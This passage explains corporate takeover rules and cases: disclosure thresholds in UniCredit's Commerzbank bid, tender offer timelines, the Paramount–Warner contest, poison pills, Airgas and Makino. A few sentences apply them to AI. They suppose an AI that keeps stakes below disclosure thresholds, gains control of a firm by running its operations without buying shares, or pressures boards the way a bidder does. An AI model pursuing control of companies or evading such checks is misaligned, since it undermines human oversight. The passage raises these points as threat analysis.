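| 18 December 2024 | 9.5% | – | 18.5% | 28% |
| 16 March 2026 | 26% | – | 4% | 30% |
| 2 June 2026 | 26.8% | 7.6% | 3.2% | 37.6% |
| 8 July 2026 | 26.8% | 17.6% | 3.2% | 47.6% |
| 3 December 2026 | 44.4% | – | 3.2% | 47.6% |

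UniCredit bought about half of its first 9% of Commerzbank from the German government, which was selling 4.49% of the bank out of the stake it had held since rescuing it in the financial crisis. UniCredit had acquired the rest on the open market, according to *Commerzbank surges as UniCredit takes 9% stake* (Maatouk, 2024). The 9% stake surprised both Commerzbank and the government, according to *UniCredit, Germany reach deal on Commerzbank takeover* (Gulf Times, 2026). They had little time to react because a single purchase doubled UniCredit's holding. UniCredit said at the time that it supported Commerzbank's management.

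The next limit applied only to banks. The Irish Times (2024) reported that UniCredit could not own more than 9.9% of Commerzbank directly without regulators' consent. UniCredit kept its direct stake at about 9.5% and used derivatives for the rest of its position. By December it had the financial benefit of 28% of the shares but less than 10% of the votes. It would gain on the derivatives if Commerzbank's shares rose while the regulators deliberated. The German government stopped selling its Commerzbank shares, and Olaf Scholz, then chancellor, called the purchases "an unfriendly attack".

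On 14 March 2025, the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest eurozone banks, approved a direct UniCredit stake of up to 29.9% in Commerzbank. The German competition authority gave its approval in April. UniCredit then began turning its derivatives into shares. By late August it owned 26% of Commerzbank, a stake worth about €10.7 billion, according to Bloomberg's *UniCredit Raises Physical Commerzbank Stake, Sparking New Rebuke* (2025).

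UniCredit's stake in Commerzbank was now close to the 30% threshold. Commerzbank was buying back its own shares, which raised UniCredit's percentage even when UniCredit bought nothing, so UniCredit had to keep adjusting its stake to stay below the threshold.

On 16 March 2026 UniCredit (2026) announced a voluntary offer to "overcome the 30% cliff-edge", and said that it did not expect to gain control. It expected to offer 0.485 of its own shares for each Commerzbank share, worth €30.80, or 4% above the market price. A bidder that wanted most of the shares would probably have offered far more, but UniCredit needed only a few percent.

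Commerzbank's board rejected the offer in May, and the German government rejected it in June. On 2 June, Za reported in *UniCredit says it met its goal in Commerzbank bid* that shareholders would get €35.75 in UniCredit shares for each Commerzbank share, which had closed at €37 the day before. Shareholders had still offered UniCredit 7.6% of the company, enough to take its stake past 30%. By the time the offer closed on 3 July, they had offered 17.6%.

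UniCredit's offer was worth less than the market price of a Commerzbank share, so independent shareholders could have got more by selling on the market. Commerzbank (2026) said in June that most of the shares offered by then came, directly or indirectly, from banks that had sold UniCredit its derivatives, and it asked BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, to investigate. Commerzbank's *FAQ on UniCredit's takeover offer* later said that only 2.7% of its institutional and retail investors had accepted, and that banks linked to UniCredit had probably borrowed many of the shares they handed over. Commerzbank was fighting the bid and had reason to play down support for it, but the low offer price makes its account fairly plausible. Some investors may still have accepted because they preferred UniCredit shares to a small stake in a bank that UniCredit was likely to control.

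UniCredit (2026) announced on 8 July that its 47.59% of Commerzbank's shares amounted to 49.65% of the votes, because nobody can vote the shares that Commerzbank has bought back. That was enough to win a shareholder vote at the usual turnout, which is 60% to 80% of the capital, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Unicredit holds 49.65 per cent of the voting rights in Commerz*. Even at 80% turnout, a little over 40% is a majority.

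A bidder that wins a shareholder vote at a German company does not immediately take charge, because a supervisory board appoints and oversees a separate board of managers. Shareholders elect ten members of Commerzbank's supervisory board, including the chair, who has a second vote in a tie. If UniCredit won those ten seats, it could choose the managers. It would still need 75% of the votes for an agreement that let it give the managers orders, and at least 90% of the shares to force out the remaining shareholders.

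Commerzbank and the government became more cooperative once UniCredit had almost half the votes. In August Commerzbank's chief executive, Bettina Orlopp, said that a merger could create value for both banks. On 15 October the ECB allowed UniCredit to own more than 30% of Commerzbank (Euronews, *Unicredit cleared by ECB to take control of Commerzbank*, 2026). In November UniCredit promised the government to keep the headquarters and stock market listing of its enlarged German business in Frankfurt, and to appoint German nationals to UniCredit's own board. The government dropped its demand to name two members of Commerzbank's supervisory board, but it still held 13.3% of the bank and made no commitment to sell.

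The last approval came from Poland, where Commerzbank has a subsidiary, according to Dow Jones' *Unicredit erhält finale Genehmigung für Commerzbank-Übernahme* (2026). UniCredit received the shares from its offer on 3 December 2026, five months after the offer closed, and now directly holds 46.3% of the votes. trend's *Unicredit erhöht Commerzbank-Anteil auf 46,3 %* (2026) reports that Orcel wants to replace almost all the shareholder representatives on the supervisory board at a special meeting on 4 February 2027, and to become its chair. UniCredit has also called for a separate vote of no confidence in each of Commerzbank's seven managers. The current chair, Jens Weidmann, has refused UniCredit's demand that the shareholder representatives leave at once. If the meeting goes as Orcel plans, UniCredit will have taken control almost 29 months after the first disclosure.

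### Who can use the warning

Commerzbank knew about UniCredit's stake 18 months before the offer. In that time it changed its chief executive, announced 3,900 job cuts and set higher profit targets. Its share price has doubled since it presented its new strategy in February 2025. These changes probably made the takeover more expensive, but they did not prevent it. They also increased the value of the shares and derivatives UniCredit already held.

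The early warning was of limited help to Commerzbank because the people who objected had no veto. The government could refuse to sell its own shares, but it could not stop others from selling theirs. The ECB had the power to refuse, but it has long encouraged mergers that would create larger European banks. A disclosure threshold protects a company only if someone who learns of the buyer has both the power and the will to act. American boards often have a strong defense in the poison pill, so early warning helps them more than it helped Commerzbank.

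A buyer can also use thresholds to work out how far it can go before the next obligation. UniCredit kept its direct stake just below 10% until it had permission to go further, and then kept its whole position just below 30% until it had an offer ready. Its opponents could see each pause, but the pauses also gave it time to prepare the next step. An AI that could plan as well as UniCredit would presumably do the same. A lower threshold would reveal such a buyer earlier, but it would also require many more reports from investors who have no interest in control.

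These rules also don't cover everything that gives someone power over a company. Section 13(d) applies to voting shares in listed companies, so it doesn't require filings from the buyer of a private company, a lender that could force a company into bankruptcy, or a supplier that a company can't replace. If an AI gained influence because managers relied on it to set prices, choose suppliers and hire staff, it would not cross any ownership threshold, however much of the company it came to run. If it did buy shares, any filing would name the person or company with legal power over them, who might not know what the AI intended.

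## Tender offers and their minimum waiting periods

Buying shares on the stock market rarely gives a hostile bidder control, because large purchases push up the price and disclosure rules soon reveal the buyer. A tender offer reaches every shareholder at once, but US rules require it to stay open for at least 20 business days, and a bidder cannot shorten that wait by working faster.

### From launch to payment

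A tender offer begins when the bidder first gives shareholders a way to accept it, such as a form to fill in. Announcing an upcoming bid does not start the waiting period. Under the rules in Deloitte's *Regulation 14D*, the bidder must file a statement with the SEC on the day the offer begins and deliver a copy to the target and to any rival bidder with an open offer. The statement identifies the bidder, its sources of money and its plans for the company.

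The bidder may not know who the shareholders are, but it can advertise the offer in a national newspaper and ask to use the target's shareholder list. Even if its board opposes the bid, the target then has two business days to decide whether to hand over the list or mail the offer to shareholders itself.

Once the bidder announces the offer, it can't buy the target's shares in any other way until the offer ends, so it has to finish buying its toehold beforehand. Deloitte's *Regulation 14E* contains this ban and most of the deadlines.

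The target's board has ten business days to recommend that shareholders accept or reject the offer, declare itself neutral, or explain why it can't take a position. It must give specific reasons and disclose whether it is negotiating with anyone else, although it can usually keep the other party's name secret until they reach an agreement.

Shareholders accept the offer by tendering their shares, which means depositing them with the bidder's agent. They can take the shares back at any time while the offer is open. Until the SEC changed the rule in 1986, they could generally do this only during the first 15 business days.

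The bidder must pay every seller the highest price it pays any of them. Someone who tenders on the first day at $30 gets $31 if the bidder later raises its offer to $31, so shareholders don't get a lower price for accepting early. If the bidder wants only some of the shares and shareholders tender more, it must buy the same proportion from each. A bidder that wants 500,000 shares and receives 800,000 buys five of every eight that each holder tendered.

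After a change in price, the offer must stay open for at least ten business days so that shareholders can consider the new terms. These ten days can overlap with the original 20, so raising the price on day 8 doesn't prolong the offer, but raising it on day 15 keeps the offer open until the end of day 24. The bidder can also extend the offer as often as it likes, but each time it must announce the extension by 9 a.m. on the next business day and disclose roughly how many shares it has received.

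Most bidders set a minimum-acceptance condition, usually just over half of the shares. If shareholders tender fewer, the bidder can return them all without paying. Without this condition, it might have to buy, for example, 35% of a company whose board still opposes it. Bidders commonly add other conditions, such as approval from competition authorities or the removal of a poison pill.

If shareholders meet the offer's conditions, the bidder must pay promptly after the offer ends. Some holders will not have tendered their shares, because they disliked the price or never read the offer. The bidder then removes them by merging the target with one of the bidder's subsidiaries, which converts the remaining shares into cash.

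A bidder with 90% of a Delaware company can complete this merger without a vote by the target's board or shareholders. With a smaller majority, it can skip the shareholder vote only under a merger agreement with the board. Baker McKenzie estimates that a friendly cash deal of this kind takes about seven weeks from signing to the final merger. A hostile bidder with 60% has enough votes to approve the merger but no agreement with the board, so it must first win over the directors or replace them.

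### What the wait is for

Before 1968, federal disclosure rules did not cover cash tender offers. A bidder could make an offer without warning, keep it open for a week or so, and buy shares in the order shareholders tendered them. Shareholders who paused to compare alternatives might find that the bidder had already bought all it wanted.

Congress responded with the Williams Act, which required bidders to disclose their plans and gave shareholders the right to withdraw tendered shares and to be treated equally. In *CTS v. Dynamics* (1987), the Supreme Court wrote that a basic purpose of the Act was to put investors "on an equal footing with the takeover bidder".

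The 20-day minimum came later, in the SEC's *Tender Offers* (1979). The SEC was mainly concerned that short offers led to hasty decisions based on incomplete information and made fraud easier. Shareholders also lost some of their reading time while documents travelled by post, often through a bank or broker. Some commenters on the proposal wanted 30 business days, but the SEC considered that unnecessarily long.

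The waiting period helps rival bidders. A board that might once have had a week to find a white knight now has about four weeks, and potential rivals know what price they have to beat. The SEC did not intend the wait to encourage rival bids. Its economists had studied 153 cash offers made between 1974 and 1978 and found that most of the recent offers had no competing bidder.

### How a two-stage offer can pressure shareholders to sell

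More time doesn't help shareholders much if the offer penalizes those who refuse. Suppose a company has a million shares, each worth $100 under its present managers. A bidder offers $110 in cash for just over half of them. It also announces that if it gets control, it will force out the remaining shareholders in a merger at $80 a share.

If everyone tenders, the bidder buys about half of each holder's shares at $110 and takes the other half at $80, an average of $95. All the shareholders would do better to refuse and keep shares worth $100. But each has to decide without knowing what the others will do. This is what a small shareholder would receive per share:

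| What the other shareholders do | This holder tenders | This holder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all tender | $95 | $80 |
| Just over half tender | $110 | $80 |
| Too few tender and the offer fails | $100 | $100 |

A shareholder never does worse by tendering than by refusing, and does much better if the offer succeeds. All the shareholders therefore tender, and the bidder gets a company worth $100 million for about $95 million without having to improve it. This is the reverse of the free-rider problem, where each shareholder gains by holding out.

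Real offers of this kind were less blunt. In April 1985 Mesa, which owned about 13% of the oil company Unocal, offered $54 a share in cash for another 37%. It planned to give the remaining shareholders securities supposedly also worth $54 a share. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion, which vLex reproduces, a federal court then made Mesa disclose that these securities, which Unocal called "junk bonds", would rank far behind the company's other debts. A shareholder who thought the securities were worth much less than $54 had a reason to tender even if they wanted the bid to fail.

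Unocal responded by offering to buy back shares from everyone except Mesa, and the Delaware court allowed it. The SEC banned such exclusions the following year, so a tender offer must now be open to every holder of the shares.

A 20-day wait gives shareholders time to understand the trap, but they can't escape it just by understanding it. The wait helps more if another bidder uses it to make a better offer. In the example, a rival could offer $101 for every share and still pay less than the first bidder's $110. Shareholders can also ask a court to set a fair value for shares that a merger takes from them, which makes a very low second price risky for the bidder.

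Indiana tried a more direct solution with the law at issue in *CTS v. Dynamics*. A bidder whose stake reached 20%, a third or half of a company could not vote the new shares unless the other shareholders agreed, and the bidder could demand a meeting within 50 days to hold that vote. Shareholders could vote against the takeover without risking being left with a minority stake after others sold, because the result applied to all of them. The Supreme Court upheld the law, although a lower court had objected that 50 days was too long when federal rules required offers to stay open for only about a month.

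Companies could face a similar trap when they decide how much control to give AI. Even if all of them would prefer to keep people in charge, each might hand decisions to AI systems because it expects competitors to do so and undercut it. Giving each company more time to decide would not change this, but a rule that applied to all of them might.

### A shorter wait for friendly deals

On 16 April 2026 the SEC's staff cut the minimum offer period to ten business days for some cash offers. To qualify, the bidder must have a merger agreement with the target and offer a fixed cash price for all the shares. No other bidder can already have announced a tender offer. The staff cited advances in technology and the risk that markets will move while an offer is open. Debevoise's *SEC Exemptive Order Reduces Minimum Tender Offer Period* (2026) confirms that hostile offers do not qualify.

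Shortening the minimum offer period from 20 days to ten takes as little as two days from the time shareholders in a friendly deal have to consider both sides. Under the ordinary rules, the board can wait until day 10 to publish its recommendation, which leaves shareholders ten days. Under the order, it must publish by 5:30 p.m. on the day after the launch, which leaves them eight. The bidder must also put the documents online, so shareholders don't have to wait for the post.

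The change is harder on rival bidders. If another bidder announces a tender offer while the first is open, the first must stay open for 20 business days from its launch, but the rival has only ten days to trigger this extension. The law firm Covington expects some friendly deals to close less than a month after signing, and advises boards to consider whether this leaves a reasonable opportunity for competing bids.

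A hostile rival then has to keep its own offer open for 20 business days. If it launches on day 8 of the friendly offer, it cannot buy any shares until the end of day 27, while the friendly bidder can buy on day 20. The rival's best hope is that its higher price persuades shareholders to withdraw their shares from the friendly offer and wait another seven business days.

The SEC's reasoning also implies that a statutory wait can shrink as technology improves. If most shareholders used AI to read offer documents, the case for giving them four weeks would be weaker. So far, though, the SEC has shortened the wait only when the target's board supports the deal.

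### The UK also limits how long a bid can last

American rules set a minimum length for a tender offer but no maximum, so a bidder can extend its offer for months. A long contest occupies the target's managers and makes it harder to hire people or reassure customers. The UK's Takeover Code, which governs bids for listed British companies, gives shareholders time to decide but also sets deadlines for the bidder.

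The first deadline can fall before there is an offer. A possible bidder normally has 28 days after an announcement names it to commit to a bid or walk away. If it walks away, it generally can't bid for six months. The target's board can agree to extend the deadline, but a hostile bidder can't count on that.

A bidder that commits to an offer has another 28 days to publish the offer document. The rest of the timetable runs from that publication:

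| Day | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 14 | The target's board must publish its response |
| 21 | The earliest day on which the offer can close |
| 39 | The target normally can't release important new information after this |
| 46 | The bidder can't improve its offer after this |
| 60 | The offer lapses if the bidder has not met its conditions |

A bidder whose offer lapses normally has to wait a year before trying again. The Takeover Panel, which enforces the UK's Takeover Code, can pause the timetable for a regulatory review or adjust it if a rival appears. The target's board generally can't block a bid without shareholders' approval.

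Paramount's offer for Warner Bros. Discovery, which opened on 8 December 2025, shows how much difference a maximum period can make. Under the UK timetable, Paramount would have had to make its final improvement by 23 January 2026 and meet its conditions by 6 February, unless the Panel had moved the dates. Paramount made its winning increase in late February. Facing a UK deadline, it might have raised its price sooner, or it might have lost.

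### Paramount's offer for Warner Bros. Discovery

On 5 December 2025, Warner agreed to sell its studio and streaming business to Netflix. Shareholders would receive $27.75 a share and keep their stake in Discovery Global, a new company that would own most of Warner's cable channels. Three days later, Paramount offered $30 a share in cash for the whole company. Cleary Gottlieb's *Paramount Skydance’s $110 Billion Acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery* (2026) gives total values, including debt, of $82.7 billion for Netflix's deal and $108.4 billion for Paramount's offer. These totals are not directly comparable because Netflix was buying less.

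Netflix's offer was better for shareholders only if Discovery Global was worth more than $2.25 a share, leaving aside delays and the risk that regulators would block a deal. Warner thought it could be worth up to $6.86, while Paramount had argued it was worth no more than 50 cents, according to TheWrap's *Paramount Launches Proxy Fight, Extends Warner Bros. Discovery Tender Offer Deadline*. Both companies had an interest in the valuation, and shareholders couldn't check it against a market price because Discovery Global's shares were not yet trading.

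Paramount's offer was due to end on 8 January, close to the earliest date the rules allowed. After Warner's board rejected it, Paramount extended the deadline to 21 January and then to 20 February. With the second extension, it disclosed that shareholders had tendered 168.5 million of Warner's 2.48 billion shares, or about 7%. Warner responded that more than 93% of its shareholders had rejected the bid.

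That was a stretch, because the 7% was weak evidence of what shareholders wanted. Paramount could not complete the purchase until regulators approved it, and it would pay the same price for shares tendered on the first day or the last, so a shareholder who wanted the $30 could wait. The 7% would have been a clear defeat if the offer had been about to close.

Paramount also tried to influence the shareholder vote that Netflix needed to win, which Warner expected to hold by April. It had already said that it would nominate directors, and in January it filed documents asking shareholders to vote against Netflix's deal. Its lawsuit was less useful because a judge refused to speed up the case, saying Paramount had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm.

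In the week of the February deadline, Paramount suggested paying an extra $1 a share and the $2.8 billion termination fee, terms that eventually won. Bloomberg reported that Netflix gave Warner permission to negotiate with Paramount for seven days. Netflix dropped out on 26 February, and Paramount and Warner signed a merger agreement the next day.

The extra dollar cost Paramount about $2.5 billion, which brought its final concessions, including the fee, to about $5.3 billion. Paramount had also strengthened its financing, with Larry Ellison raising his guarantee from $40.4 billion to $45.7 billion and the lenders raising their commitments from $54 billion to $57.5 billion.

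Warner's shareholders approved the merger in April, and Paramount took over Warner through that merger without having to buy shares through its tender offer. The tender offer's speed was of little use by then, because regulators were still reviewing the deal. Manfredi (2026) notes in *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery's $110 Billion Merger Closes* that, besides the twelve states that sued, the Writers' Guild opposed the deal in court. The deal did not close until 6 October.

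### Why the offer worked with so few shares tendered

Paramount's offer put pressure on Warner's board mainly because it threatened the shareholder vote on Netflix's deal. Delaware requires the holders of a majority of all outstanding shares to approve a merger, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Shareholders could reject Netflix's deal without tendering any shares to Paramount, and Paramount's offer gave them more reason to do so because they no longer had to fear being left without a buyer.

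The tender offer also forced Warner's board, which had turned down Paramount's earlier bids privately, to publish its reasons. Paramount learned from them what to address, starting with the doubts about its financing that led to Larry Ellison's guarantee.

Netflix also responded to the pressure, switching by late January from an offer partly in its own shares to one entirely in cash. This made its offer easier to compare with Paramount's and meant that a fall in Netflix's share price could no longer reduce the offer's value.

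Launching early also gave Paramount a head start with regulators, because a bidder can begin the US antitrust review of a tender offer without the target's cooperation. By late January, more than a month before the merger agreement, the Justice Department had asked for more information about both Paramount's offer and Netflix's deal.

Paramount might have won with a private offer of $31 and the fee, since Netflix would not pay more. Netflix's shares rose almost 9% in early trading after it withdrew, which suggests that its investors were relieved. But Bloomberg reported that Warner's chief executive, David Zaslav, had stopped answering David Ellison's messages, so Warner might not have seriously considered a private offer. The tender offer kept Paramount's price in front of shareholders until the board was willing to talk.

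An AI seeking control of a company could use the same kind of pressure without owning much of it. It would need to offer something to the people who can overrule the board and convince them it could deliver. Paramount's offer became credible only after one of the world's richest men personally guaranteed more than $40 billion.

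## Poison pills and what they do to a bidder

A tender offer lets a bidder bypass the board and offer to buy shares directly from shareholders. A poison pill makes buying shares beyond a set level so expensive that a bidder who wants control has to persuade the directors to cancel the pill or persuade shareholders to vote in new directors.

### How a board sets up a pill

In a poison pill, formally called a shareholder rights plan, the board attaches to each share a right to buy new shares at a steep discount. Shareholders can use these rights only if someone's stake crosses a set trigger without the board's approval, and that holder is excluded. The usual trigger is 15%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hostile M&A Activity Could Spur Comeback of Takeover Defenses* (2025), an article by two lawyers at a firm that defends companies against bids. Applying a trigger mostly requires counting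 shares rather than proving what the buyer intends, so something similar might help to limit AI systems.

An American board can adopt a pill without asking shareholders. Many companies keep a finished draft "on the shelf" so that the directors can adopt it quickly. Sidley's *The comeback of hostile takeovers*, written by advisers to target companies in 2020, explains that speed matters because a bidder that reveals a stake of 10% to 15% may still be buying. If the board needs several days to draft a pill, the bidder could have 20% or 25% by the time the pill is ready.

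The directors can cancel the pill by redeeming the rights, and they would do so for a bidder whose offer they accept. Companies now generally avoid pills that last longer than a year because the firms that advise large investors on how to vote object to them.

### What it costs to cross the trigger

Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $50 each, and a bidder that ignores the pill ends up with 20 million of them. Each of the other 80 million shares carries the right to buy one new share for $25. If the holders use all their rights, the company issues 80 million new shares and receives $2 billion. The company's value rises from $5 billion to $7 billion, but it is now divided among 180 million shares, so each share is worth about $38.89.

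| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total shares | 100 million | 180 million |
| Value of one share | $50 | $38.89 |
| Bidder's stake | 20% | 11.1% |
| Value of the bidder's shares | $1,000 million | $778 million |
| Value of the other shares, minus the $2 billion paid for new ones | $4,000 million | $4,222 million |

The bidder loses about $222 million, and the other shareholders gain the same amount. The bidder also now needs a little over 70 million more shares for a majority, up from a little over 30 million. Buying that majority would cost $2.7 billion even at the lower share price, up from $1.5 billion at the earlier market price.

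The other shareholders have a strong reason to use their rights. A shareholder with one old share who pays $25 ends up with two shares worth $77.78 in total, or $52.78 after the payment, while one who does nothing is left with one share worth about $38.89. A pill works against the bidder through the same kind of pressure that pushes shareholders to sell to the bidder in a two-stage tender offer, which is the fear of being left behind.

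The board also decides how severe the pill is. If each right bought three new shares at $25 instead of one, the bidder would lose about $353 million and its stake would fall to 5.9%.

### Why bidders almost never cross it

A bidder knows the trigger and the terms of the rights in advance, so it can avoid the loss by keeping its stake just below the trigger. It can still make a tender offer for the whole company on the condition that the pill is removed, because it then doesn't have to buy any shares while the pill is in force.

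A very rich bidder that was willing to lose $222 million still would not get control of a $5 billion company. It would have 11.1% of the shares and face the same hostile board, which could adopt another pill before the bidder bought more.

The target also has reasons to avoid this outcome, since it would have to issue 80 million shares and find a use for $2 billion it hadn't needed. Both sides do better if the bidder stops and they argue about the price, or about who should sit on the board.

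### The limits that Delaware judges set

Directors who fight a takeover may be protecting the company or their own jobs, so Delaware's judges examine takeover defences more closely than ordinary business decisions. The test they apply comes from the 1985 case in which Unocal fought off Mesa's two-stage offer. Chandler's opinion in *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc.* (2011) traces how later cases developed it.

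Under the Unocal test, the board must first show that an honest investigation gave it reasonable grounds to see the bid as a threat to the company. It must then show that its response was reasonable in relation to that threat. A response fails if it forces shareholders to accept the managers' alternative, or if it leaves the bidder with no realistic way to win control.

The Delaware Supreme Court applied this test to the pill later in 1985, in Moran v. Household. The board of Household International had adopted a pill as a precaution against two-stage offers, when it faced no specific bid. The court upheld the pill, partly because a bidder could still get around it by replacing the directors, all of whom stood for election every year. It also warned that if an offer came, the board could not arbitrarily refuse to cancel the pill.

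This left open how long a board could keep a pill in place against an offer that didn't coerce shareholders into selling, such as one that paid the same cash price for every share. In 1988 a lower-court judge, William Allen, suggested in a case about Interco that the board could use the pill to gain time to look for a better alternative. Once it had taken the time it needed, shareholders should usually be able to decide for themselves.

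The Delaware Supreme Court later rejected that approach and accepted that a low price could be a threat on its own. The reasoning, called substantive coercion, is that shareholders might sell too cheaply because they don't believe what the directors tell them about the company's value. The term is odd because nobody forces the shareholders to sell. Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman, the law professors who introduced it in 1989, knew that boards could abuse the argument. They wanted judges to accept it only from managers who could show in detail how their own plan would leave shareholders better off than the bid.

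### How Airgas held off Air Products

Airgas was a leading American supplier of gas in cylinders. Air Products, a larger industrial gas company, considered buying it in 2007 but found the shares too expensive. The shares were cheaper after the financial crisis, and on 15 October 2009 Air Products' chief executive, John McGlade, privately approached Airgas's founder and chief executive, Peter McCausland.

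| Date | Offer per share | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2009 | $60 | Private, in Air Products shares |
| 17 December 2009 | $62 | Private, in cash and shares |
| 11 February 2010 | $60 | Tender offer, all cash |
| 8 July 2010 | $63.50 | Tender offer, all cash |
| 6 September 2010 | $65.50 | Tender offer, all cash |
| 9 December 2010 | $70 | Tender offer, all cash, "best and final" |

Airgas's board unanimously rejected every offer, arguing that Air Products was trying to buy the company before its profits and share price recovered from the recession. This was a fair description, since McGlade had told Air Products' board in January 2010 that it was the right time to buy because Airgas's business had yet to recover.

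Airgas had a pill with a 15% trigger, and Air Products owned only about 2% of the shares. Air Products therefore made its tender offer conditional on the pill being removed and a majority of the shares being tendered. Airgas had other defences, including a charter rule that could require a 67% vote for a merger with a large shareholder, but it was the pill that stopped Air Products from buying the shares.

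Air Products also campaigned for board seats. Airgas changed its bylaws in April so that it could hold its annual meeting later than August, which gave it more time to show better results. At the meeting on 15 September 2010, shareholders elected all three of Air Products' candidates. McCausland lost his seat, but eight days later the board created a tenth seat and gave it to him.

Airgas had a staggered board, so Air Products would need a second annual meeting to win a majority of the seats. Shareholders had voted to move that meeting to January 2011, but the Delaware Supreme Court struck down the change on 23 November 2010.

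Meanwhile, the two companies had started talking. On 2 November Airgas told Air Products that its own shares were worth at least $78 each in a sale. Executives met two days later for an hour and a half and could not agree. Air Products then raised its offer to $70 a share, 61% above Airgas's share price before it announced its bid, and said it would go no higher.

The three new directors, whom Air Products had nominated, asked for advice from another investment bank. The board hired Credit Suisse, which concluded that the offer of $70 a share was too low. On 21 December all ten directors rejected it. John Clancey, one of the three, told the others, "We have to protect the pill." He later explained that without it, holders of 51% of the shares might sell for $70 and leave the other 49% with little choice.

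Air Products had promised voters that its candidates would be independent, and they were. Jones Day's *Delaware Chancery Court Upholds Poison Pill in Takeover Battle for Airgas* (2011) suggests that the campaign might have worked if the candidates had promised to cancel the pill. But that promise might have appealed less to shareholders who wanted a higher price.

Air Products and some Airgas shareholders asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to order Airgas's board to cancel the pill. Chandler, the judge, refused on 15 February 2011, a year after the tender offer began. He accepted that the directors honestly believed the price was too low and had relied on good advice. He also found that a majority of shareholders would probably sell anyway, since many were short-term investors who had bought after the bid to profit from a deal. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's decisions, the risk that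 they would sell for too little was enough of a threat to justify the pill.

Chandler made clear that he would have preferred a different rule. He believed the pill had done its job, because shareholders had seen four quarters of results and knew what the board thought of the offer. Airgas's executives had testified that shareholders had all the information they needed. Chandler also denied that a board could "just say never" to a bid. It would still have to justify its defences in court, and the bidder could still try to elect a majority of the directors. Rather than wait for another election, Air Products dropped its bid after the ruling, as Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Upholds Poison Pill of Airgas and Air Products Walks Away* (2011) reported. Sixteen months had passed since McGlade's first approach.

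### A trigger that was too low

The Airgas case showed how long a pill can stay in place. A case about the Williams Companies, an American energy business, dealt with how low the threshold for triggering one should be.

Twenty-one public companies adopted poison pills during the early turmoil of the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Horvath (2021) in *Court of Chancery Enjoins COVID-19 Poison Pill Targeting Activist Stockholders*. Williams adopted its pill on 20 March 2020, with a trigger of only 5%. It was not responding to any particular investor, according to *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation* by Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, the law firm that represented the shareholders who sued.

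The pill also defined acting together very broadly. Under a "daisy chain" clause, two investors could count as acting together if both had cooperated with a third, even if they had never dealt with each other. Several funds with small stakes could together cross 5% without meaning to, so even talking to other shareholders about the company became risky.

On 26 February 2021 Vice Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick struck down the pill. She called its combination of features extreme and unprecedented, as Bloomberg Law's *Williams Cos. 'Unprecedented' 5% Poison Pill Trigger Struck Down* (2021) reported. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Chancery Court Strikes Down "Unprecedented" Poison Pill* (2021) concludes that a hypothetical threat can't justify a pill broad enough to interfere with harmless uses of shareholders' rights. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision later that year, according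 to Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Delaware Justices Affirm BLB&G's Post-Trial Win in Williams* (2021).

Household's board hadn't faced a specific bid either, and its pill survived. The different outcomes make sense if courts accept a pill because it still lets a bidder seek control through a shareholder vote. A 15% trigger stops a bidder from buying control but lets it own a sizeable stake and look for allies. Williams's pill could have made it dangerous even to look for allies.

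### Nidec's bid for Makino

Pills are much rarer outside the US, but Makino Milling Machine, a Japanese maker of machine tools, used one successfully in 2025. In late December 2024 Nidec, which makes electric motors, announced a surprise plan to buy Makino for ¥11,000 a share, or about ¥257 billion ($1.8 billion) in total. The price was 42% above Makino's closing price on 26 December, according to RTTNews' *Nidec Withdraws Tender Offer To Acquire Makino Milling Machine* (2025).

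Makino asked Nidec to delay the offer so that it could consider other buyers. When Nidec gave no firm answer, Makino announced a defence plan on 19 March 2025, according to Chambers' *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025* (2025). If Nidec refused to wait, Makino would give its shareholders rights to new shares, but Nidec could not use those rights. Law.asia's *Court ruling on Makino's takeover defence against NIDEC* puts the requested delay at about a month. Nidec could meet this request by starting the offer later or keeping it open longer.

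Nidec launched its tender offer on 4 April as planned. Six days later Makino's board voted to issue the rights, provided a simple majority approved the plan at the June shareholder meeting. That vote is an important difference from Airgas, whose shareholders never voted on the pill itself.

On 16 April, Nidec asked the Tokyo District Court to block the rights, and the court dismissed the request on 7 May (Nidec, *Notice Regarding the Decision to Dismiss Petition for Provisional Injunction*, 2025). The next day Nidec said it would withdraw its offer because the rights would make the purchase uneconomic, and the withdrawal took effect on 9 May (Nidec, 2025). Makino's shares fell by as much as 21% that day, their biggest intraday fall on record, The Japan Times reported.

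Nobody had used the rights, and the shareholders had not yet voted. Nidec might have won the vote, since it was offering a large premium. But waiting until June would have given Makino time to find another buyer, which was why Makino had asked for a delay.

### Other buyers and asset sales

A pill gives the board time but doesn't give shareholders an alternative to the bidder's offer, so boards often use the time to look for a white knight. When Nidec withdrew, Makino was still working on proposals from other suitors, and Reuters had reported talks with the American investment firm Carlyle, according to Bloomberg Law's *Makino Milling Shares Sink as Nidec Abandons Takeover Bid* (2025).

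Makino's white knight was MBK Partners, an investment fund based in South Korea. But on 22 April 2026 the Japanese government blocked the purchase on national security grounds, only the second time it had used its foreign investment law this way, according to K&L Gates' *Japan Blocks Foreign Acquisition on National Security Grounds, Signaling Increased Scrutiny* (2026). MBK dropped its plan, and by 30 April Makino was considering a proposal from a Japanese fund, according to Jiji Press' *Asian Fund MBK Cancels Makino Milling Machine Bid* (2026). Makino had still not been sold almost a year after Nidec withdrew.

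A white knight gives the board more say in who buys the company, but the company still loses its independence. To stay independent, a company can instead sell or spin off a division, bring in a new investor, or pay cash to its shareholders, which Sidley lists as alternatives to a bid. Selling the division the bidder most wants may end the bidder's interest. But the company can't easily get the division back, whereas a board can cancel a pill whenever it likes.

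### Do pills protect shareholders or managers?

Martin Lipton invented the pill, and his law firm defended Airgas. The Lipton Archive's *Delaware Court Reaffirms the Poison Pill* (2011) describes the pill as a way to level the playing field between corporate raiders and boards. A board that is able to refuse an offer can negotiate with the bidder, which thousands of separate shareholders can't do. A pill also protects shareholders from two-stage offers, and few people object to that use.

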